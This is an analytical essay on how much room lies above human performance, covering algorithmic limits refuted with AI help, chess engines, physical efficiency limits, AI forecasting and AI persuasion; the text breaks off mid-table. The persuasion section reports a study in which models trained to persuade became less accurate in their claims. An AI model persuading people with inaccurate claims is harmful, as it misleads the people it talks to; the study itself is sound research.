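Gwern's distinction between worst and typical cases doesn't answer the argument from irreducibility, because that argument is about one particular process. Gwern's appeal to approximation does help with some questions. We can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, and about half the cells in the central column of Rule 30 seem to be black. Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems contain pockets of order like these, but they don't help an agent that needs to know the colour of one specific cell.

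The best way around these limits is to change the problem. An engineer can choose a machine whose behavior is easy to calculate, and an agent that can correct its course doesn't need to foresee every step. For example, a machine can keep a pinball on course by nudging it back after each bounce.

More computing also helps, and irreducibility is a much milder limit than exponential growth in the work required. Simulating a system of fixed size for twice as many steps takes twice as much work, so a million times more computing allows a million times more steps. If the work doubled with each step, the same increase would add only about 20 steps. Weather forecasters already simulate ten days in far less than ten days. But the extra steps come from faster hardware, and a cleverer agent with the same hardware would gain little. A small advantage in a contest survives only if one side can simulate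 further ahead than the other. If neither can simulate the process faster than it happens, the result depends on luck.

Irreducibility also gives some support to the premise that we can't foresee a smarter agent's options. If an AI's behavior is irreducible, its makers can find out what it will do only by running it. But Rule 30 would be just as hard to predict, and it doesn't achieve anything.

### Proven limits and assumed ones

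Mathematicians have proved some limits. There are n! ways to order n items, and one comparison between two items can at best halve the number of remaining possibilities. So any method that sorts a million items by comparing them needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Gwern points out that we can often avoid this limit. A program that sorts numbers by their digits doesn't compare them, so the theorem doesn't apply.

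In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in chess, extended to boards of any size, takes exponential time whether or not P equals NP. Chess programs still easily beat the best humans, because they can play better than people without playing perfectly.

Most of the limits people cite are only assumptions. Fortnow explained in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that computer scientists lacked the tools to prove strong limits, so they relied on hardness assumptions that nobody was likely to disprove soon.

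The 3SUM hypothesis was one of the standard hypotheses. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. A well-known method takes about n² steps, and the hypothesis is that no method can lower the exponent, even to 1.9999. A similar hypothesis covers all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two places on a map of n places, which takes about n³ steps with known methods.

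The evidence for both consisted mainly of decades of failed attempts. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (drafted in 2024, published in 2026), Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger at Computational Complexity, called the hypotheses widely believed but regretted that 3SUM has no counterpart to the theorem linking NP-hard problems to the whole of NP. *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space* (Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, February 2026) still described 3SUM as a "long-standing barrier".

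### How the 3SUM hypothesis fell

Eight months later, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses. An internal Anthropic model discovered the algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it, and Claude checked the main results in the proof-checking language Lean.

Researchers already knew how to turn both problems into a question about overlapping sets. The input is two families of N sets, all drawn from a small pool of D items, and a list of pairs with one set from each family. The task is to find which listed pairs have an item in common. If the list contains N²/√D pairs, checking them one at a time takes about N²√D steps. Fast matrix multiplication finds the overlaps for all N² possible pairs in roughly N² steps, but most of those pairs are not on the list. The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063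 steps, fewer than it would take to write down an answer for every possible pair.

It does this by sharing work between the answers. Karingula and Lovett (2026) give a simpler version in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*. In their basic step, each answer is the sum of six shared products minus one product of its own. There are 6/k shared products per answer, where we can choose k. If k is 81, there is one shared product for every 13.5 answers. The algorithm repeats this step on smaller and smaller pieces of the problem and skips every piece that contributes only to unwanted answers.

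The algorithm builds on an identity published by Arnold Schönhage in 1981 and a method published by Don Coppersmith in 1982. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. So experts could have found this valuable idea for over forty years but didn't, even though many of them had studied the problem. They could recognise it once they saw it, so it wasn't strongly uncontainable.

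Mathematicians had also proved that 3SUM takes about n² steps for methods that use only certain simple tests on three numbers at a time. The proof is still correct, but the new algorithm isn't limited to those tests, so the limit applies only within a model, as with the security proofs for Wi-Fi.

### How much the new algorithms save

The new exponent for 3SUM is 1.9992, down from 2, so the number of steps falls by a factor of n^0.0008. For a billion numbers, that is about 1.6 per cent fewer steps. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10^376 numbers. For shortest paths the exponent is 2.9995, which reduces the steps by about 0.7 per cent on a map of a million places.

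These figures ignore constant factors, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the ones in their method "enormous". The old methods are almost certainly faster on any list that fits in a computer. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists an even smaller gain. A new way to multiply two n-digit numbers lowers the exponent on log n in the running time from 1 to about 1 − 1.6 × 10^−55. Even for numbers with 10^80 digits, this would save less than one part in 10^54.

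The refutation is therefore good evidence that an accepted limit can be wrong, but not that large improvements are possible. That could change if further improvements follow. Gasarch suggests replacing the 3SUM hypothesis with a weaker one, that no method can beat n^1.5. For a billion numbers, a method that reached n^1.5 would need about 32,000 times fewer steps than an n^2 method. Because of known reductions, any improvement would also give faster methods for dozens of related problems.

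Later in October, models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Under the hypothesis, any method takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. According to *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic's model found the core algorithm without human input.

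Fortnow gives the exponent in OpenAI's version as roughly n × log log n / √(log n). This eventually becomes a tiny fraction of n, but very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent for a million variables is about 967,000. Older methods take about 1.31^n steps, equivalent to an exponent of only 390,000. On these assumptions, the new method would be faster only beyond 10^160 variables. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that it will never beat the programs people use for such problems. It also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

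AI has established limits as well as broken them. In November, OpenAI proved a lower bound on the complexity of matrix multiplication that matches the best known method (*Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

### Linear programming and lattices

Linear programming has far more everyday uses than 3SUM. It finds the best plan when each part of a plan adds to the costs and counts toward the limits in proportion to its size. For example, it can find the cheapest way to supply a hundred shops from ten warehouses. The possible plans form a many-sided shape, and Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 moves along its edges from corner to corner until no neighbouring corner is better. The method is usually quick, but on some specially built shapes it takes exponentially many steps. Methods that are always reasonably quick have existed since 1979, but they may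 need more arithmetic steps when the numbers have more digits.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning one without that dependence. Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in optimisation, describes it in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) as the answer to one of the field's two big open problems. This is a much more fundamental advance than lowering an exponent by 0.0008, but its practical value may still be small. Companies already solve linear programs with millions of variables. If a company's software finds the cheapest plan, a new algorithm can only find it sooner, and a strongly polynomial one isn't necessarily faster on ordinary problems.

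OpenAI resolved the other big problem by disproving the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path along the edges joins any two corners of such a shape. On some shapes, therefore, the simplex method would be slow even if it always chose the best next edge. The strongly polynomial algorithm shows that this limit applies to methods that move along edges, not to linear programming in general.

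In cryptography, a faster algorithm can be worth a great deal, because the security of a message depends on nobody being able to solve a certain problem in time. Many of the systems meant to resist quantum computers rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found about them. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The other gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means a cost such as n^(log n). With n at 1,024 and logarithms to base 2, that is 2^100 steps, compared with 2^1,024 for an exponential method. (These numbers illustrate the type of growth, not the cost of the actual attack.)

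In theory, this is a far larger improvement than the one for 3SUM. But a panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards based on lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve and advises organisations to keep moving to cryptography that resists quantum computers.

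An attacker gains nothing when the time needed to break a code falls from a trillion years to a billion, but a great deal when it falls from a year to a day. We therefore can't judge the returns to a mathematical advance by its size alone, because they depend on whether it makes an attack feasible. Basu and Sabin report that AI has not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption. They also quote Aaronson as "virtually certain" that AI companies are holding back important cryptographic results, so the models may have found more than the published papers show.

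## Headroom where the optimum is known or can be approached

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. For most tasks nobody knows the best possible performance, but in some games and some branches of engineering people have calculated it or can estimate it. Even there, the size of the gap depends on how we measure it.

### One gap on three scales

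Suppose a game is a draw with perfect play, and a player's first mistake loses. Anna makes a mistake on one move in 100, and Ben on one in 1,000.

| | Anna | Ben | Perfect player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong moves | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| Right moves | 99% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Games lost to a perfect player, 50 moves a side | 39% | 5% | None |
| Games lost to a perfect player, 500 moves a side | 99% | 39% | None |

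Anna has only one percentage point of headroom in her share of right moves, but Ben's error rate is a tenth of hers. If they play each other at 50 moves a side, most games are drawn, but he wins about ten for each one he loses. At 500 moves a side, he wins about 91 per cent of all games.

A large win rate can therefore come from a small gap in quality. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that if the best humans play chess at 99 per cent of the optimum and computers at 99.9 per cent, the computers might still win every game. We can tell from a lopsided score which player is better, but not how far either is from optimal play.

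The right scale for measuring headroom depends on what the agent wants. Someone in a contest cares about winning, whereas a delivery driver whose route is 1 per cent too long loses only about 1 per cent of his time and fuel.

### Counting mistakes exactly

*Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) distinguishes three levels of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it, as with Hex on large boards. It is weakly solved if we also have a strategy that achieves this result from the starting position, as with checkers. It is strongly solved if we know how to play perfectly from every position that can arise, including those that follow mistakes, and only then can we check every move a person makes.

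The tables of perfect play for chess endings are strong solutions. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used them to measure human error. They collected every position with six pieces or fewer from about 200 million amateur games on an internet server and a million games from international tournaments. They counted a move as a blunder only if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. Excluding positions that were already lost left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players.

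How often people blundered depended heavily on β, the fraction of legal moves that were blunders. A simple formula fits the results fairly well:

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

Here c is how many times more likely a player is to choose a particular sound move than a particular blunder. It was about 15 for the amateurs, most of whom were playing very fast games, and about 100 for the tournament players. If half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of 6.3 per cent for amateurs and 1.0 per cent for tournament players. If nine-tenths are blunders, the rates rise to 37.5 and 8.3 per cent. Strong players therefore have considerable headroom in dangerous positions, even with only six pieces on the board.

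Blunder rates fell as ratings rose, but the decline slowed among the best players. The difficulty of the position often mattered more than the player's skill. Players rated 2,700, among the best in the world, blundered more often in positions where 90% of the available moves were wrong than weak amateurs did in positions where 30% were. In a few common positions, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones.

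Counting mistakes against an endgame table misses the skill of setting an opponent hard problems. Two moves may both keep a draw, while one is much harder to answer. The table lists both as draws, so a player can make no mistakes and still win fewer games than one who sets traps. Against fallible opponents, counting mistakes therefore underestimates the headroom measured in wins.

### How far chess programs are above people

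Elo ratings predict the results of chess games. A player rated 400 points above her opponent should score about 0.91 points a game, counting a draw as half a point. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts human ratings at roughly 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* rates the program Stockfish at 3,700, compared with the human record of 2,882 set by Magnus Carlsen. At his peak, Carlsen could expect to score about one point in 112 games against Stockfish, probably from two draws.

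These ratings are hard to compare with human ones because the best programs rarely play people on equal terms. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Banks (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4,093 on one list and 3,829 on another, each for a form of chess with altered starting positions. Pohl (2026), who tests chess programs, calls his own ratings "Celo" to discourage that comparison.

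Handicap matches avoid this problem because they measure how much material a program can give up and still match its opponent. According to Alexander, the best humans could win with a one-pawn advantage when computers first overtook them, but now need about 2.4 pawns. He infers that the best human play is at least that far below the optimum.

Published matches suggest that the figure depends greatly on how fast the game is. Many involve versions of the program Leela that grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs on his home computers. The table uses Kaufman's values from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), which are about 3 pawns for a missing knight, 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen.

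| Human side | Speed | Program's handicap | Score, program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rapid | Two pawns | 6.5–1.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Knight (3 pawns) | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Rook (4 pawns) | 9.5–4.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet, faster than blitz | Queen (8 pawns) | Drawn match |
| Joel Benjamin | Classical | Knight (3 pawns) | 3–4 after seven games |
| Players rated 1,900 to 2,463 | Classical | Rook (4 pawns) | 22–9 |

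Nakamura is one of the world's strongest players of fast chess. He played his two-pawn match against another program, Komodo Dragon, as Kaufman reports in *GM Lenderman vs Dragon, two pawns and move Rapid*. Kaufman gives the results against Leela in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Benjamin's score comes from Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

For slow games, a handicap of 2.4 pawns looks about right. Kaufman estimates that Leela without a knight is an even match for a grandmaster rated about 2,600 at classical speed. The best players are stronger, so they should need somewhat less than three pawns.

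For fast games, the figure is much too low. Playing blitz without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. Kaufman later offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat Leela over 30 blitz games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won by 20 to 14. Alexander mentions that the AI model Fable was convinced no program could win after giving up a queen. That may be true of slow chess, but it looks doubtful for bullet, where Nakamura only drew.

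Kaufman estimates that the difference between blitz and classical play at rook odds is about 600 rating points, so any measurement of human headroom should be reported with the time the humans have to think.

The Jerusalem games also show that small mistakes can decide a result. The website Lichess gives each player an accuracy score out of 100 by comparing their moves with a program's choices. Nobody who started a rook ahead won with an accuracy below 97, and some people lost with 90 to 92. The Leela versions also steer towards positions that people find confusing, so their results measure skill at beating humans as well as skill at chess.

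### Is chess near its ceiling?

Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world chess champion, wrote that experts agreed a properly played game ought to be a draw. But three-quarters of the games in his 1886 title match had a winner, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). In Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, fewer than a quarter of the slow games had a winner.

Chess programs also draw more often as they play better. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), DeepMind's program AlphaZero drew more games against itself when it had a minute per move instead of a second, and White's average score fell from 51.8 to 50.8 per cent. In a test described on a chess-programming forum, in *HERT book is drawish*, Stockfish 11 drew 71 per cent of its games against itself from balanced openings, and Stockfish 16.1 drew 94 per cent.

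Draws are even more common in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs. Jon Edwards writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that strong tournaments now regularly end without a win. He became world champion with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, the programs are close to the best result they can get against each other from the normal starting position. Each copy of Stockfish 16.1 lost about 3 per cent of its games to the other. A perfect player that beat Stockfish in that same share of games and drew the rest would be rated only 11 points higher. A perfect player might win more often than that by punishing mistakes that both copies miss, or by steering the game into positions that are harder for Stockfish to play.

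Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the finals of the main championship for chess programs, where draws fell from 81 in 100 games in early 2019 to 36 in 2026. *Question, how do you define balanced opening, unbalanced opening, advantageous opening* (2024) explains that the organisers choose openings that favour one side, and each program plays both sides. The fall in draws therefore doesn't mean that the programs got worse.

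Lopsided openings also reveal differences in strength that draws would hide. Pohl uses openings in which White starts about a pawn ahead. In 27,000 such games with Stockfish 19, White won 36.4 per cent and Black won 0.1 per cent. Stockfish 19 (September 2026) rated 94 points above Stockfish 16 (June 2023). The Stockfish team reports that version 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18, while Pohl measured a gain of 30.

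Extra thinking time brings chess programs diminishing returns. In rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, the program Dragon scored 56.2 per cent against itself when it had four seconds and its opponent two, but only 53.4 per cent when it had 16 seconds and its opponent eight. Programs' results from balanced openings are thus nearing a plateau, while their skill in difficult positions is still improving. Handicap play leaves more room for improvement, because a program that starts a rook down is still far from a draw.

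### Levels that a player cannot see

People find it hard to judge their own headroom. In Yudkowsky's story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a small-town chess player, Mr Humman, believes he has reached the top tier of chess, where nobody is truly better than anyone else. He gives himself a 40 per cent chance against a visiting International Master, odds that would require him to have a rating of about 2,330. The visitor plays two other people at the same time, edits an essay between moves and wins easily. Humman sees no danger until he loses his last rook, and he attributes his defeat to luck.

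The player concedes only that the master was faster, because he noticed no ideas in the game that were new to him. To see that the master's moves were better, he would have to judge positions better than he can. Edwards had a similar experience with real games. He checked his cherished old correspondence games with modern programs and found serious errors in almost all of them. In 1996 he had won a tournament with nine more wins than losses, when neither he nor his opponents had programs strong enough to show how much their play could still improve.

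Someone who sees no room for improvement may therefore be unable to see it, although a perfect tic-tac-toe player would be right to see none. Humman's mistake is a reason to distrust our own sense of being near the top, but we can't infer from it how many levels lie above us in some other domain.

Stockfish also plays below the optimum. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* gives the example of a fortress, a position in which one side has extra pieces but no way to break through. A person can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning until its search reaches the draw under the fifty-move rule. A commenter explains that such positions are rare and that fixing the problem historically hasn't added enough playing strength to justify the extra complexity. The essay concludes that a program can be far better than people overall while misjudging positions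 that a beginner understands.

### Engineering against physical limits

Engineers sometimes know the best possible performance without knowing how to reach it. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that a noisy channel with a given bandwidth and signal power can carry messages reliably only up to a certain rate. Error-correcting codes approach this rate by adding redundant bits, which let the receiver correct errors. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues described a code that needed only about 1 per cent more power than Shannon's minimum.

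Sadi Carnot found a limit on the efficiency of heat engines in 1824. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T_h and releases it at T_c can turn at most 1 − T_c/T_h of the heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. A modern gas turbine burns fuel at about 1,600 °C, so with surroundings at 15 °C its limit is about 85 per cent.

In 1961, William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated a limit on the efficiency of solar cells made from one light-absorbing material. Such a cell can't use photons with too little energy to free an electron, and when a photon has more than enough, the surplus becomes heat. With the best material, the cell can convert at most about 33.7 per cent of the energy in ordinary sunlight into electricity.

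In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

| Device | Limit | Best or recent performance | Largest improvement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting code | Shannon's minimum power | About 1% above the minimum | 1.01 times |
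| Large electric motor | 100% efficiency | About 99% | 1.01 times |
| Solar cell with one absorbing material | 33.7% efficiency | About 29% | 1.2 times |
| Gas-fired power station | About 85% efficiency | About 64% | 1.3 times |
| Computer chip | 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased | About 4.4 × 10^-13 joules per 16-bit operation | About 150,000 times |

The chip is Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, and the last figure assumes that each arithmetic operation erases a thousand bits. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid erasing information, so Landauer's minimum needn't apply to every calculation. But nobody knows how much of the gap engineers can close.

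The choice of scale matters here too. Raising a motor's efficiency from 99 to 99.5 per cent adds almost nothing to its output but halves the waste heat, which may limit how small the motor can be.

### Vinding's argument and a reply

The philosopher Magnus Vinding uses limits like these to argue against explosive growth. He points out that many important technologies are already too close to their physical limits to improve by further orders of magnitude. Early eighteenth-century steam engines turned less than 1 per cent of their fuel's energy into useful work. The best gas-fired power stations are more than sixty times as efficient, but no engineer, however intelligent, could double their efficiency.

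This is a strong argument about devices because it doesn't require us to list a smarter engineer's options. Carnot's limit, for example, applies to every heat engine working between the same two temperatures, including those nobody has thought of.

But a limit on one device doesn't limit other ways of achieving the same goal. An electric heater already turns all its electricity into heat, but a heat pump uses the same electricity to bring in heat from outdoors, and typically delivers three or four times as much. Someone who wants a warm room can also insulate the walls. Similarly, an engineer whose code has reached Shannon's limit can still get more pictures from a space probe by compressing them before transmission or building a larger dish on Earth.

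Solar engineers have got around the efficiency limit of single-material cells in two ways. They have stacked several materials that absorb different colours of light, and the best such cells convert over 47 per cent of concentrated sunlight. They have also made ordinary panels far cheaper. Between 1976 and 2019 the price per watt fell by more than 99 per cent, while the efficiency of commercial panels only roughly doubled, so measuring efficiency alone would miss nearly all of the improvement. However, much of the fall in price came from larger factories and accumulated experience, so it wasn't due to better thinking alone.

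Vinding's argument is therefore much stronger for goals that depend on one particular device than for goals that people can reach in many ways. But the reply doesn't show that large gains remain, because the alternatives also have limits. With 0 °C outdoors and 20 °C indoors, even a perfect heat pump delivers less than fifteen times as much energy in heat as it uses in electricity. Once the room is warm enough, a better heating system can only reduce the cost of keeping it that way.

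## Headroom where the optimum is unknown

Nobody can calculate the best possible way to diagnose a patient or forecast a war. But if something does the task better than people, people must fall short of the optimum by at least the difference. Suppose the best doctors identify 60 per cent of a set of rare diseases and a machine with the same information identifies 70 per cent. Doctors then have at least ten percentage points of headroom, and perhaps more, since the machine may itself be far from optimal.

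This method can't show that headroom is small. If the machine scores 60 per cent, as doctors do, doctors may have reached the limit, or the machine may miss the same things because it learnt from them. A higher score may also come from training on every medical journal and never tiring, rather than from methods that would surprise a doctor.

### The prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor name two tasks at which they think people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

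Narayanan and Kapoor observe that modern people have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. They treat AI as another tool, so they compare it with people who use AI, not with people working unaided. They see slowness as the main human weakness and the reason machines beat us at chess, but they argue that few real tasks need fast reactions or long high-speed calculations. For the exceptions, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they say people can build narrow tools and keep overall control. In many other areas they expect a high "irreducible error", caused by randomness in the events themselves, which no skill can remove.

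The prediction depends on how much error is irreducible. Some surely is, but the essay gives no measurement. Its stated aim is to describe a worldview rather than defend a proposition. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, lists the claims about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will falsify.

### Parity with superforecasters

ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasting, compares language models with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. Its scores are based on the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

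The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead of the best model, a lead equal to about a year of progress, and projected parity for November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the leading system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 per cent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure is about 15 per cent. These results are compatible with equality but don't prove it, because a test can easily miss a small difference.

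*Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasting services, objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and worked largely alone. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers, and experiments have found that teams beat individuals. The difference between teams and individuals also matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because they had teams in mind.

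The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the first problem by collecting new human forecasts for each tournament. Its spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Adding weaker bots didn't help, as a team of all 274 finished 12 points behind.

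The prediction about forecasting has held so far. But a machine that will surpass people has to match them first, so we would expect parity at this stage whether or not people are near the limit. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander treats the prediction as a test case and expects a decisive answer within two years.

### Forecasters and the market price

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar websites, where a crowd has already put a probability, or price, on each event. Forecasters see this price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026, a pseudonym) calculates what a forecaster would score by repeating it. The scores below are from August 2026, on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100.

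| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50 per cent | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The test models did hardly better than chance without the market price. They did better when given the price, but would have done better still by copying it exactly. Of the 527 entrants that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because a few among so many entrants will look good by luck.

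The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest, and each would pass if tested alone. Dominus thinks it fair to test them separately because other people had singled them out beforehand. This seems right for the superforecasters, whose forecasts date from 2024, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which drew attention by topping the same leaderboard. On the 57 settled market questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so their error was about 17 per cent lower. If that isn't luck, the market's forecasts also fell short of the best achievable accuracy.

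The test was also harder than it looks because it compared forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, while entrants saw a price ten days older. The newer price had 9 per cent less error, so anyone relying on the older one had to make up for ten days of news it didn't reflect.

A tie between AI and superforecasters is weak evidence of a shared limit if both rely on the same crowd's forecasts. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. It also describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system relied heavily on market trackers and only matched the market on American interest-rate decisions. Superforecasters can read prices too, but in September 2025 they put the chance of a rate cut at 100 per cent while the market stayed in the low 90s. They were right, though one event isn't much evidence.

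### How much room forecasting has left

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander uses three analogies, which he calls anchors, to estimate the limit of forecasting. His scale puts the average person at about 0, professional superforecasters at 35, the best human team (Samotsvety) at 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster at 100.

Alexander's first anchor is a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and colleagues, which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports and 6 per cent on films' box-office takings. He assumes that the best possible AI will beat the best people by a similar margin. For the second anchor, he assumes it will beat Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary superforecasters. For the third, he assumes that the best chess players are about three pawns short of perfect play and that there is a comparable gap in forecasting.

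To show what the scores mean, he imagines an event with a market probability of 50 per cent. The third column shows the AI's average forecast for events that then happen. The last column follows from the third if the AI's probabilities are accurate.

| Anchor | Best possible score | Average forecast if the event happens | Typical distance from the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets over simple models | 56 | 54% | 14 points |
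| Samotsvety over superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 17 points |
| Perfect chess over the best people | 85 | 62% | 24 points |

An average gain of 4 to 12 percentage points reflects larger disagreements with the market on individual events. If accurate forecasts average 50 per cent overall and have variance V, their average for events that happen is 0.5 + 2V. If that average is 54 per cent, V is 0.02 and a typical forecast is about 36 or 64 per cent. Someone who correctly gives 64 per cent to an event priced at 50 can expect to earn 28 cents on each dollar bet.

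The anchors show how large the gain would be if forecasting resembled other cases, but they don't measure the limit of forecasting. Alexander admits that some of his numbers come from rough arithmetic with AI help, and that his scale stretches some differences and shrinks others. The chess anchor looks especially weak, because chess has nothing like the noise that makes next year's election hard to predict.

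Alexander has a better argument against treating Reeves's results as a ceiling. Sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Markets beat a constant guess of 50 per cent by about 0.04 Brier points in sport, while Metaculus's professionals beat it by about 0.13, mostly on geopolitical questions. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters.

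### Larger models of the world

In his 2017 paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala considered where an AI's advantage over human experts might come from. He accepted that errors build up over time and limit prediction, but argued that people may be far from those limits. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than other forecasters looking 100 days ahead, though the superforecasters probably didn't consider vastly more factors.

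Sotala cites research by the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. Klein suspected that working memory sets this limit. A computer model can have thousands of variables, and an AI could investigate many parts of a question at once and combine the results. Human teams already gain from dividing the work, even though each member must read much of the same material and can share findings only as fast as people write and read.

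de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes something similar in practice. He is a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, and he estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. de Neufville thinks the judgment of AI systems is generally worse than ours, but that they need less of it because they can look things up where a person would guess. On this account, forecasting has gained from speed and thoroughness. A skilled person with enough time would understand every step.

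Speed can still be valuable. One company founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Astral Codex Ten attributes such profits partly to the ability to check hundreds of markets a week. The founder didn't expect to repeat the feat, because his program had already taken the easy money.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* also lists professions in which experience doesn't bring good performance, including stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and parole officers. People in these jobs seldom get quick, clear feedback, while chess masters and weather forecasters do. They may have a lot of headroom because they rarely learn from their mistakes. Or the outcomes may be mostly unpredictable. We can't tell which explanation is right from poor human performance alone.

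### Persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and co-authors had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. These methods worked by getting the models to include more information, but they also made the models' claims less accurate.

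*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved the ratings, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

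| Persuader | Change in agreement | Lead of unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|
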